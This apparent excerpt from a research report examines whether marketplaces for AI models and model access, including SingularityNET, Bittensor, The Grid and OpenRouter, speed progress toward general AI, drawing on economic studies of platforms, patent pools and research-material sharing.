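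Good evaluation could ease the problem. A cheap preliminary test can rule out most pairs, and a market can pay people to run the expensive tests on the rest. Users also do some testing for free when they try a model on their own work, though they mostly learn whether it suits them, not whether it is the best available.

### Getting both sides to join

A marketplace can't do any of this until people use it, and neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to join until the other group does. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) calls this the "chicken-and-egg problem" and studies how platforms use prices to solve it.

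In a simple model of a platform, the number of trades is proportional to the share of buyers willing to take part multiplied by the share of sellers willing to take part. If half of each group takes part, a quarter of the possible trades happen. If the platform lets sellers in free, it might attract 90% of them. Even if it then has to charge buyers more and only 40% of them take part, 36% of the possible trades happen. Many platforms therefore lose money on one group and earn it from the other. Makers of games consoles sell the consoles cheaply and charge game developers, while makers of operating systems have tended to help developers and charge users.

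The method fails if the platform runs out of money before enough people join, and AI marketplaces face the same risk. Even if it succeeds, it may not speed up invention, because the platform's owner wants the most profitable set of trades, and a million routine translations may earn more than a few sales of an unusual research tool.

Competition between platforms can leave inventors with more of what buyers pay. Rochet and Tirole observe that a shop can refuse a payment card with high fees if most of its customers also carry one with lower fees. If buyers of AI services likewise use several platforms at once, which is called multihoming, a developer can list a model on just the platform with the lowest fee, so platforms have to charge developers less.

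### Selling knowledge before anyone has seen it

A cheaper way to train models can be hard to sell even on a busy market, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. He noted that the problem would disappear if the seller could control how the information was used, but thought the law could never fully ensure this, because using information productively reveals at least part of it.

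Buyers may then base their offers on what similar information was worth in the past. If earlier training methods saved their buyers $100,000 on average, buyers may offer only about $100,000 for a method that would save them $1 million. Its inventor would do better to use it privately or take a job at a laboratory that can use it.

Selling a model's answers avoids much of this difficulty. The online shop can send a model 50 of its own emails and judge the replies without receiving the weights. But a customer who asks for a legal opinion may be unable to judge the answer, and a buyer who has inspected every row of a dataset already has the dataset. Selling answers also reveals part of the model, because a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

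Arrow's wider conclusion is a problem for both markets and free pools. Information costs very little to pass on, so people would make the best use of what already exists if it were free, but then nobody would earn anything by producing more. Arrow also thought that large corporations with many projects could bear the risk of research better than small firms, because a few successes can pay for the failures. This favours the big laboratories over a market of small suppliers.

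The theory cannot settle whether restricted access or weak rewards hinder invention more. Some evidence comes from a few historical episodes that changed who could use an invention or a research material.

### When rivals pooled their patents

In a patent pool, several firms combine their patents as if a single firm owned them. The firms no longer have to sue one another, and a newcomer can get one licence instead of negotiating with each owner. Economists therefore expected pools to encourage innovation.

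Lampe and Moser (2009), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, studied the first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, which lasted from 1856 to 1877. They compared members and outside firms before, during and after the pool, and found that patenting fell while it was active, particularly among members. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because firms that have stopped suing each other have less reason to patent small improvements. Lampe and Moser therefore also recorded how many stitches per minute new machines could sew. Sewing speeds began to improve more slowly for both members and outsiders as soon as the pool began, and improvement picked up again only after it ended.

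A single pool cannot prove much about pools in general. This one also ended as the last of its important patents expired, which could have revived competition by itself. In *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (2011), a later paper, Lampe and Moser looked at new firms and again found signs that the pool had discouraged work on the technology it controlled. They also suggest that it diverted research elsewhere. If so, some of the invention that seemed to be missing took place outside the pool.

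A larger sample comes from the 1930s, when the American government relaxed its enforcement of competition law during the New Deal and firms formed pools in many industries. Lampe and Moser studied 20 of these industries, comparing patents in the pooled technologies with patents in related technologies outside the pools, before and after each pool began. *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012), a post on the patent-law blog Written Description, reports that patenting fell 16% after a pool was created, relative to what it would otherwise have been.

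Lampe and Moser found the decline mainly where a pool had combined substitutes, which are competing firms' patents on different ways of doing the same job. A firm that shares in the income from its rival's method gains less by inventing a better one. Pools of patents that are useful only together do not create this problem, and they may prevent much litigation.

### When researchers could use one another's materials

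Biologists often need the same living cells that an earlier study used. A biological resource centre stores such cells, checks that they are correctly labelled, and sends them to researchers for a fee. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) asked whether these centres increase the amount of research that builds on a discovery. Scientists tend to deposit the important materials, so comparing deposited materials with others would not be enough to answer this.

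They therefore used cases in which a whole collection moved to a resource centre for reasons unrelated to the promise of any particular item, such as a laboratory losing its funding. They compared citations to the original articles before and after the move, using similar articles whose materials had not moved as the comparison group. Citations rose by more than half. The centres charged for their materials, so access apparently need not be free, but it has to be affordable and open to strangers, and buyers must be able to trust that the materials are what the label says.

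In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two important kinds and imposed strict terms on academics who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made the mice much easier for academics to obtain and share. The study compared these mice with mice engineered by other methods, which the agreements did not cover. Citations to the papers describing the newly accessible mice rose relative to citations to the papers describing the comparison mice. Much of the increase came from new researchers and new lines of work, which suggests that the old terms had deterred the experiments DuPont was least likely to think of.

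The sequencing of the human genome is the closest thing to a test of how a company selling access affects invention. Around 2000, the company Celera competed with the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. Celera charged commercial users for its data and barred them from passing it on. The public project released its data freely, and by 2003 it had sequenced Celera's genes too. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's genes led to about 20 to 30% less later research and product development, such as genetic tests, and the effect persisted after they became public.

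This doesn't show that society would have been better off without Celera. Williams compared genes that had already been sequenced, so her estimate leaves out any speedup in sequencing that came from the prospect of sales. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had little effect on later research. The harm seems to depend on the terms of access, and ownership by itself need not cause any.

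### What each AI arrangement resembles

The pools brought together firms that had been competing to improve the same product, which weakened their incentive to improve it. The resource centre and the mouse agreements gave research materials to outsiders without reducing competition among them. The studies also measured different things. Lampe and Moser counted inventions in the pooled technology, while the studies of cells, mice and genes counted what other people did with a shared input. One arrangement could easily have both effects, helping outsiders build on a technology while discouraging its owners from improving it.

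A free model repository is most like the biological resource centre. Strangers can build on its models, and each model's creator keeps competing with everyone else. But a repository that accepts almost any upload lacks the checks that made the centre's materials trustworthy. Users have to find out for themselves whether a model is as good as described, which is the same evaluation problem that recombination creates.

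A laboratory's API is more like Celera's database than a patent pool or an open collection, because customers pay to use something that they cannot pass on. Laboratories also commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. The evidence from Celera suggests that such terms reduce how much others build on the model. However, customers can still make a great many products with it, and the income may pay for a better model.

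A paid marketplace could resemble either. If independent developers set their own prices and keep the income from their own models, each has a reason to outdo the others, which avoids the pool's main danger. If they share the income from a common bundle regardless of whose model customers use, a developer gets only a small part of the reward for an improvement. This is close to the arrangement that went badly in the 1930s. Even with strong competition, a marketplace where sellers offer only answers also gives outsiders less to build on than a resource centre does.

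### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these studies measured whether the frontier advanced. A new drug may be only slightly better than the old one, and a citation may show only that a scientist chose one mouse over another. More follow-on research could therefore mean that many people reach results similar to the best existing ones. In AI, this would bring other groups closer to the frontier without advancing it.

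Training a frontier model also takes a huge investment in one place, whereas a sewing-machine firm could improve its needle with a few mechanics and a biologist can run a useful experiment on a single strain of mice. Many small improvements to shared models cannot replace the investment in training, though an AI laboratory might copy the best of them into its next training run.

Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead, partly because approval is slow. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time, so revenue could affect their research much sooner. The restrictions may also hinder research less than they did in biology, because a closed model that is a year old may already have an open-weight substitute.

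Finally, unlike sewing machines, AI models can test other models, write the code that connects two services, and look for errors in each other's work. As they get better at this, testing half a million pairs or coordinating a hundred specialists could become affordable for a large laboratory as much as for a market.

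## What became of the marketplaces built to reach general intelligence?

Several companies have built marketplaces much like the ones that Miller, Drexler and Goertzel described. Most attracted less trade than their founders hoped, but not always for the same reason. A marketplace that lacks customers might still succeed later, but more customers would not solve the problem if its sellers offer nothing better than a large laboratory's model.

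### SingularityNET opens for business

In December 2017, before it had any AI services to sell, SingularityNET raised $36 million in about a minute by selling a crypto token called AGI. Customers would later use the token to pay for services, but many buyers may have just expected its price to rise, so the sale showed that investors liked the idea without showing that anyone needed the services.

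A public beta of the marketplace followed in February 2019, after two stress tests with volunteers. According to FF News, the first services were to include gene annotation, speech recognition, object detection, and image and emotion recognition. SingularityNET aimed them at companies and developers who wanted to add AI to their own systems. In an interview reported in The Sociable's *SingularityNET launches decentralized AI marketplace*, Goertzel also said that AIs cooperating on the platform would form "a primordial digital ooze out of which intelligence can evolve".

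A seller on SingularityNET keeps the model on its own server and runs a small program, called a daemon, that receives requests from the network. The seller also lists the service in a registry on the blockchain, where customers can find it. Before buying anything, a customer deposits crypto tokens in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds them until the seller has earned them.

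Suppose a customer deposits 100 crypto tokens for a speech-recognition service that charges one token per recording. With the first recording, the customer's software sends a signed promise to pay one token. With the second, it sends a new promise to pay two in total, and with the third, a promise to pay three. The daemon checks each promise before letting the request through. After 40 recordings, the seller presents the latest promise to the escrow contract and collects 40 tokens in a single transaction. SingularityNET's code documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that free trial calls use a different kind of signature.

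This arrangement avoids a separate blockchain payment for every recording. Public blockchains handle few transactions per second and charge a fee for each, so those payments could easily cost more than the speech recognition. The escrow contract also lets strangers trade without trusting each other to pay. However, it cannot detect a bad transcript, and a customer who receives one can do little except stop buying.

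### How much did anyone buy?

SingularityNET does not seem to have published how many paid calls its marketplace handled or how much the sellers earned. The blockchain's public records cannot supply these figures, because one settlement may cover a few calls or thousands. According to the summary in *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI* (Morano, 2025), the organisation's report for 2024 highlighted research, partnerships and a new AI Music Lab.

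The best independent evidence is *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of ten projects. Mafrur considered SingularityNET's adoption gradual but growing and its transaction volume modest, but gave no numbers for either. Many of the services differed little from what customers could already get through ordinary APIs, or for free from sites such as Hugging Face.

A crypto token's price is a poor substitute for sales figures. Mafrur cites research that found abnormal gains in AI-related crypto tokens after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, peaking above 41% within two weeks. OpenAI had built ChatGPT without any of these networks, so the rise is very unlikely to have reflected a sudden increase in the work they were doing.

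Paying with crypto tokens probably put some customers off, since they first had to set up a digital wallet and buy the tokens. SingularityNET tried to make this easier by offering PayPal as an alternative, and most services allow some free calls, according to its product description in SoftwareOne's *AI Marketplace*. If payment had been the main obstacle, PayPal should have removed much of it.

More likely, customers had little reason to use the marketplaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold a broad range of AI services with free allowances and technical support. A developer with a better speech recogniser could also sell it through an ordinary API and be paid in dollars. In an announcement reposted by The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026), SingularityNET claimed that a later beta version brought its marketplace close to rivalling the big technology firms and put it ahead of them in some respects.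 It based this claim partly on easier integration and more ways to pay, neither of which improves the services themselves.

The marketplace was meant to serve programs as well as people, with AI services finding and hiring one another. The platform does let one service call and pay another, but API Evangelist's *SingularityNET*, a profile of the platform's technical interfaces, rates the documentation as readable for people and of little use to machines.

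SingularityNET could also pay developers before customers did. Under its Deep Funding programme, developers submit proposals and holders of the crypto token vote on which to fund. Grants can fill a marketplace with services, but developers who depend on them have to persuade voters, who may never use those services.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance starts again

In 2024 SingularityNET announced a merger with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that trade with each other, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a marketplace for data. The merged group was named the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. CUDOS, a smaller project that rents out computing power, also joined. The partners began to combine their crypto tokens into one, which gave holders a common interest but did not bring in customers. By November 2025, the ASI Alliance listed only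 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS as its founders, and no longer Ocean Protocol.

That month the alliance released two technologies, described in SecurityBrief Asia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025). One was a development network for ASI:Chain, a blockchain designed for billions of AI agents. Programmers could use the network to try out applications and transfer test assets. The other was the first alpha version of Hyperon, which continues Goertzel's OpenCog project. Developers can use Hyperon to combine neural networks, logic and evolving programs, all drawing on a shared store of knowledge called Atomspace.

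Together they are meant to support more ambitious exchanges than the 2019 marketplace did. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that Hyperon lets systems "share intermediate cognitive state, not just pass API calls around". This comes close to the trade in learned content that Robin Hanson expected in 2008. Yudkowsky's objection about incompatible concepts applies less if both AIs are built on Hyperon. But the leading language models aren't built on it, so they could join only by exchanging text or code, as they already can elsewhere.

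The alliance reported that the alpha version was fast at sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and that later modules would handle denser ones. This was a practical limit because large neural networks spend most of their time on dense calculations.

Goertzel expected the earliest demand to come from markets for computing power and from groups of agents with a shared memory. SingularityNET had not launched the public test network or the main network, so nearly eight years after its token sale it was again building for customers it did not yet have.

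In the meantime, the alliance had a cloud service to sell. It announced in a press release in The Defiant, *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025), that the service was processing live work, renting out chips and running models for developers. This is an inference provider's business, which may bring in revenue but does not require AIs to trade with one another.

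### Bittensor pays suppliers before customers arrive

Bittensor takes a different approach to the shortage of customers by rewarding participants with newly issued crypto tokens, called TAO. Its network is divided into subnets, each for one kind of task, such as processing language or classifying images. Participants called miners run the models, and others called validators send them questions and score the replies. Miners with better scores receive more TAO.

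Suppose a subnet has 100 TAO to distribute among three miners, excluding the shares for validators and the subnet's owner. If the miners' combined scores are 50%, 30% and 20%, they receive 50, 30 and 20 TAO, even if no customer has asked for anything. Existing TAO holders in effect pay, because each new token slightly dilutes the ones they own. The miners can cover their electricity bills only while somebody is willing to buy the TAO they earn.

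This addresses the chicken-and-egg problem that Rochet and Tirole studied by supporting sellers generously until buyers come. It also makes the number of miners a poor measure of demand, since a subnet could have hundreds of miners and hardly any customers.

Miners earn most by pleasing the validators. If validators ask the same kind of question every day, a miner with a model tuned to that question will earn more than one with a broadly capable model. Validators may also favour miners they own. Bittensor's scoring rule gives more influence to validators who have deposited more TAO, and reduces any score that validators with most of the deposited TAO don't support. A validator who cheats alone therefore gains little, but a group that controls most of the deposits could reward itself. Mafrur lists such collusion and deliberate sabotage of models among the network's risks.

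Scoring also takes more work as more miners join, so evaluation can become the bottleneck, as it does when people combine models from a large pool.

The hedge fund Numerai has an easier version of this problem. It collects predictions about financial markets from data scientists around the world, who stake its crypto token on their models and lose part of the stake when a model performs badly. Numerai is itself the customer, and it can eventually check the predictions against what the market did. Most AI services can't be checked this way, because many of the tasks they do, such as answering legal questions, have no published correct answers. Numerai's method may therefore spread more easily to other forecasting problems than to general-purpose AI.

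### Ten crypto-token projects and their common weaknesses

Mafrur's review covers ten projects, including SingularityNET, Bittensor and Numerai. The other seven include markets for data, computing power and digital characters. Mafrur compared what AI does in each project, where the computing happens, what the crypto token is for, and how the project expects to make money.

Only one of the ten, Cortex, runs its models on the blockchain itself, and few people have adopted it. The others do all or most of the AI work on ordinary computers and use the blockchain for listings, payments and records. Their customers have to trust whoever operates the computer, as a laboratory's customers do, but often have no service agreement or support desk.

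The projects have responses to most of the weaknesses that Mafrur found, though none of the responses is complete:

| Weakness | What projects have tried | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot verify that a seller ran the promised model | Escrow, delayed payment, reputation scores | None of these guarantees a correct result |
| Blockchains are too slow for every request | SingularityNET bundles payments; Fetch.ai built a faster chain | Ordinary APIs usually still respond better |
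| Networks have less computing power than large companies | Bittensor divides work among subnets | Capacity and efficiency remain far lower |
| Services and data vary in quality | Numerai and Ocean ask people to stake crypto tokens on good ones | Groups can manipulate the ratings |
| Many models and datasets are free elsewhere | Ocean lets customers train on private data without seeing it | Adoption takes time |
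| Wallets and crypto tokens confuse newcomers | Simpler interfaces, built-in assistants | Cloud platforms are much easier to use |

The first weakness is the hardest to remove. Cryptographers can now prove that a particular model produced an answer from a particular input, but so far this is practical only for small models. Buyers could use such a proof to detect a seller who secretly substituted a cheaper model, but not to tell whether the promised model's answer was correct.

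Alternatively, a network can send the same job to several suppliers and pay them only if their answers match. With three suppliers, the customer pays about three times as much, and if all three run the same model, their answers may contain the same mistake and still match.

Ocean's answer to free alternatives is the most promising one for AI progress. With Ocean, a hospital could let outsiders train a model on its records without handing them over, which might open up data that no laboratory can buy. This resource argument for a market holds even if the services on sale are unremarkable.

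Mafrur concludes that some of these networks risk being used mainly for speculation. The review relies on published papers and the projects' own documents. It doesn't test the services by, for example, comparing one on SingularityNET with a similar one from Google. It is therefore better evidence about how the networks are built than about how well their services perform.

### Algorithmia and the GPT Store

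Two conventional marketplaces help distinguish the problems of crypto tokens from those of marketplaces in general. Algorithmia, a Seattle start-up, let developers upload algorithms that customers could call through an API. Customers paid per use and authors could earn a royalty, much as Miller and Drexler had proposed in 1988. The company later concentrated on software that helped large firms run their own models, and DataRobot bought it in 2021. Firms apparently valued Algorithmia's software for running models more than the outside developers' algorithms it was built to sell.

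OpenAI's GPT Store opened in January 2024 with many sellers and potential customers. OpenAI said people had already created more than three million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, documents or connections to other services. ChatGPT's existing users could try them without opening a new account or buying a crypto token.

But every custom GPT ran on OpenAI's models, so an outside builder could write excellent instructions for planning a wedding but could not offer a model better than OpenAI's best. Many users could have typed similar instructions themselves, though the store could help those who did not know how to ask for what the models could already do. OpenAI planned to pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs, and began with a small test group.

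### An exchange that was its own supplier

The Grid, which launched in 2025, sells model output on an exchange, roughly as wheat is sold on a commodity exchange. Customers request a type of work and a quality level rather than a named model. For example, they request "code-max" for the hardest programming tasks. The Grid publishes minimum standards for quality, speed and length of text, and sends each request to the cheapest supplier that meets them. Customers can also resell unused tokens, which are units of model text rather than crypto tokens.

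An exchange like this needs several suppliers to create much competition. In April 2026, The Grid's *Market Participants* said that the company was itself "serving as a supplier" and that several others would join later. This is consistent with reports that the exchange had one active supplier, although the wording does not quite rule out a second. The Grid's *Introduction* says that suppliers compete on every order but does not say how many there are.

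At least in the spring, then, The Grid had no independent sellers, but it did have a plan for checking them. The Grid's *Getting Started as a Supplier* describes an assessment before a supplier joins and continued checks afterwards, some by testers who pose as customers. As long as the company is the supplier on its own exchange, though, it is judging its own work.

Even with many suppliers, the design would mostly reward lower prices. Suppose two models meet the standard for "code-max", one barely and the other by a wide margin. If the first costs $4 and the second $5, the customer gets the first. The better model's developer earns nothing from the order and would have to wait for The Grid to raise the standard or add a higher tier. The exchange also offers the latest models from particular laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer can use it and keep buying from those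 laboratories.

Agents can buy on The Grid too. An agent asks for access, a person approves it once, and the agent can then get a key to buy with.

### Agents that hire agents

In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where AI agents can find, hire and pay one another. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that fifty firms had taken part in a private trial. The agents pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens whose price is tied to the dollar, which protects sellers from large price swings. They also build lasting reputations, and developers can connect agents made with common tools such as Claude Code.

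OKX's marketing chief estimated that trade by autonomous agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years. The company gave no figures for trade on its own marketplace, which had just opened. Albert Castellana, who co-founded the blockchain network GenLayer, told reporters that the largest obstacles were finding services and resolving friction between programs. He thought OKX's wide reach gave it an advantage. That reach should help with finding services, but much less with resolving disputes over whether an agent did its job.

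### A missing ingredient, or several

SingularityNET seems to have suffered mainly from a lack of buyers, because customers had no strong reason to leave the established companies. Bittensor can pay many sellers but has trouble telling which are good. The Grid began with too few sellers. The GPT Store had plenty of buyers and sellers but didn't offer anyone a better model. Algorithmia's case is harder to explain, because a company may abandon a working marketplace just because another business is more profitable.

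These explanations are partly guesses, because nobody has run the same marketplace with and without a crypto token, or with and without good quality checks. Timing also matters. SingularityNET started when AI services were narrow, and general language models later took over many of the jobs it might have divided among specialists. A marketplace with the same design could do better if it opened after agents became reliable. The cases also come from projects that attracted publicity or investment, so they could easily leave out a small market that works well for one industry.

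None of these networks is known to have been the first to reach a general-purpose capability. Mafrur does not credit any of the ten projects with a model ahead of the large laboratories' models, and judges that they have struggled to offer anything clearly better than centralised services. Some of their work may prove valuable. SingularityNET's best-known offshoots include Rejuve, which applies AI to biological data on ageing, and NuNet, which shares out computing power. Participants in Bittensor have trained language models together on pooled computers.

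## What do sales of model access show, and do they pay for better models?

Laboratories and aggregators were selling plenty of ordinary model access while the marketplaces built for general intelligence looked for customers. These sales could bring general-purpose AI sooner if the money funds better models. The effect depends on who receives the money and how much extra progress it can produce.

### The records of OpenRouter and Azure

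Demirer and colleagues give the fullest account of this trade. They combined usage figures and prices from OpenRouter's public pages, up to December 2025, with Microsoft's records of which models firms used on its Azure cloud from mid-2023 to mid-2025. OpenRouter offers nearly every model sold through an API, but it publishes mostly totals. The Azure records follow individual firms, though only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure at the time. Two of the four authors worked at Microsoft and a third had a post at Amazon, and both companies sell model access.

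During 2025, the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, the number of creators from 43 to 85, and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. Nearly all the new creators published open-weight models, while the number of creators of closed models stayed at ten from April. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counted a similar rise in language-model developers, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive. The growth in inference providers is evidence that more companies offer access to models, but not that the best models have become more capable.

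Buyers also changed models quickly. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. A laboratory with a better model can therefore win customers within weeks and lose them within months.

Demirer and colleagues used only the OpenRouter data in the version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract repeats the findings on entry, prices and turnover, but omits those on how strongly buyers respond to prices and how many models each firm uses. Those two findings come from the 2025 working paper, in which the researchers call their estimates of buyers' response to prices preliminary.

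### Cheaper tokens and better models

Two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the cheapest model that performed as well cost about a thousandth as much. *The Price of Progress* found that prices for the same performance fell only five- to tenfold a year, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of models and tests.

Buyers mostly used the savings to get better models. The average price they paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million prompt tokens throughout 2025, while the median benchmark score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an Artificial Analysis index. Laboratories encouraged this by improving their models without changing the price. Anthropic, for example, charged about the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

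Even so, few buyers wanted the best model. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored more than 0.7. Models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, while those used for translation scored 0.32 and cost users 17 cents per million prompt tokens. A laboratory can therefore earn a lot from a cheap, fairly good model, so its total sales overstate how much reason it has to build a model better than today's best.

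*LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes passages from the 2026 version that attribute the fall in prices to better methods, better hardware and competition. *The Price of Progress* gives much the same explanation. Of these three causes, an aggregator contributes directly only to competition.

### What happens to spending when the price halves?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, halving the price doubles use, so total spending (the price multiplied by the number of tokens) stays the same. A price cut raises spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

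Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing providers running the same open-weight model on the same day. Because the weights are identical, a provider that gains customers after a price cut probably gains them because of the price. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, at which halving the price multiplies use by 2.16 and raises spending by 8%. But given the statistical uncertainty, the true elasticity could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, so halving the price could do anything from cutting spending by 19% to raising it by 41%.

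Demand across the whole market probably responds less to price than this. When one provider cuts its price, many of its new tokens come from competitors running the same model, and OpenRouter's software moves some of them automatically. If every provider cut its price at once, none could gain tokens from the others. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices increase total spending in the short run.

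A student thesis by Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, looked at larger groups of models, such as all of one developer's flagship models. Its main estimate of price elasticity was 0.78, at which halving the price would cut spending by 14%. But Lisk had to assume a size for the market outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption raised the estimate to 1.10.

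Buyers probably respond more strongly over several years because they have time to find new uses. According to passages from the 2026 version that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, a firm can get access with only an API key and a few lines of code, but a hospital also has to redesign its procedures, get regulatory clearance and retrain its staff. OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripled in the six months that Lisk studied, but better models and new customers could explain much of that growth, so the tripling is not a measure of long-run elasticity.

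Even when customers spend the same amount, the reason for a price cut affects how much money is left for research. Suppose a laboratory sells a billion tokens at $2 per million, and running the model costs 80 cents per million. It takes in $2,000 and has $1,200 left. If a competitor forces it to halve the price and use doubles, it still takes in $2,000 but spends $1,600 running the model, which leaves $400. If the price halves because the model costs half as much to run, the same doubling in use leaves $1,200. A marketplace that lowers prices through competition can therefore leave laboratories with less to spend on the next model.

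### Firms try several models but mostly use one

Buyers could also make a marketplace more valuable by combining models from different sellers. The share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. However, most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them.

Demirer and colleagues think most of these firms were experimenting. A firm counts as multihoming if it gives a new model a few test jobs or replaces an old model halfway through the month. Firms have good reasons to settle on one model afterwards. A firm has adapted its instructions to that model and checked the results, and it would have to repeat this work for a second. The second model may also save little. If it is 20% cheaper on a tenth of the work, the firm cuts its bill by only 2%.

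Azure sold few widely used models from creators other than OpenAI, so a firm that bought OpenAI's models there and Claude directly from Anthropic would look like a customer of OpenAI alone. The extent of multihoming may therefore be greater than it appears.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps mix models from different creators. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and DeepSeek's models were also popular. This is compatible with the Azure data, because an app has many users and each can stick to a favourite model.

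Different models were also popular for different kinds of work. Over 2025, use within programming, health and marketing was about as concentrated as if two or three equally large firms supplied each. Models therefore specialise to some extent, but mostly by serving different buyers. Little in these figures resembles the example in the patchwork AGI paper, in which several specialists each do part of the work on one financial report.

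### Most of the tokens, but much less of the money

In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, largely because inference providers compete to serve them. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 providers on OpenRouter, while GPT-5 had only two, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Yet buyers spent little on open models in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that these models handled 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September but received 4% of the spending. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, which earned the most among open models.

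Figures for open models' share of tokens in 2025 differ. Demirer and colleagues say it was consistently below 30% in one part of their paper, but give 45% for August in another. Nagle and Yue found a share between 15% and 30% over the summer. Lisk found 25% for the six months to February 2026.

The open-weight share then grew quickly. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by mid-April 2026, Chinese open-weight laboratories alone handled more than half of the tokens of OpenRouter's nine largest vendors. The investor Tunguz (2026) put all open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to a named model, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a June post he revised in August. A later Mozilla report, relayed by NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens as gap to frontier*, also found that open-weight models had a majority of tokens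 and that the seven most used models all had open weights. These are outsiders' analyses of OpenRouter's data, and they don't all count the same models. Free promotions also inflate the totals, as Dataconomy reports for MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model.

Open models can account for most tokens but less than half of spending. Nagle and Yue put the average price per million tokens in the summer of 2025 at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, 100 million tokens, split using Tunguz's 69.1% open share, would cost about $73, of which $16, or 22%, would be for open models. Codesota points out that some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others', which would make the open share of spending even smaller. Prices have changed since 2025, so the 22% is an illustration, not an estimate for 2026.

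OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly app developers, often at young companies. About half of the tokens in late 2025 were for programming, and about 15% were for role-play. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and large firms often contract directly with a laboratory. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market. OpenRouter's own usage study, *State of AI* (2026), covers 100 trillion tokens, as many as Azure processed in one quarter of 2025.

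Nagle and Yue expect OpenRouter's customers to favor open models more than other buyers do, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. The data also leave out firms that run open models on their own computers, and counting them would partly offset this bias. The open share of the whole market could still be well below OpenRouter's, so these data are weak grounds for assuming that most AI use has moved to open models.

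### A bargain for buyers could be a loss for laboratories

Many buyers in 2025 paid for a closed model when a better-scoring open one was cheaper. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B got 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions and cost 18 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 got 67% and cost $2, but buyers still used it far more.

Nagle and Yue calculated that if every such buyer switched, spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70%. If the rest of the market behaved in the same way, switching would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025. This figure is very rough, because it extrapolates from a platform with around 1% of the market to the other 99%. It also ignores every reason to prefer a closed model other than price and benchmark scores. Buyers may care about privacy, support or reliability, and in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* Nagle says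 that how organisations weigh safety and reliability is still an open question. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

The buyers' savings would be lost revenue for sellers, which matters more for the pace of AI. A marketplace that helped every buyer find the best deal might cost the labs that train closed models billions of dollars a year. Buyers could spend some of the savings on more tokens, but at an elasticity near one their total spending would not rise much, and much of the money would go to inference providers.

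The creators of open models would not necessarily make up for the lost investment. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the creator. They attribute the openness that these benefits don't explain to longer-term considerations. A creator with enough money can afford to wait for later benefits, but one that needs this year's sales to pay for next year's training often cannot.

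### From a sale to a training run

A laboratory first has to use the money from sales to run the model for customers, pay its staff and cover its other costs. It can then use what is left to buy or rent chips for research and the next training run. Investors usually contribute as well.

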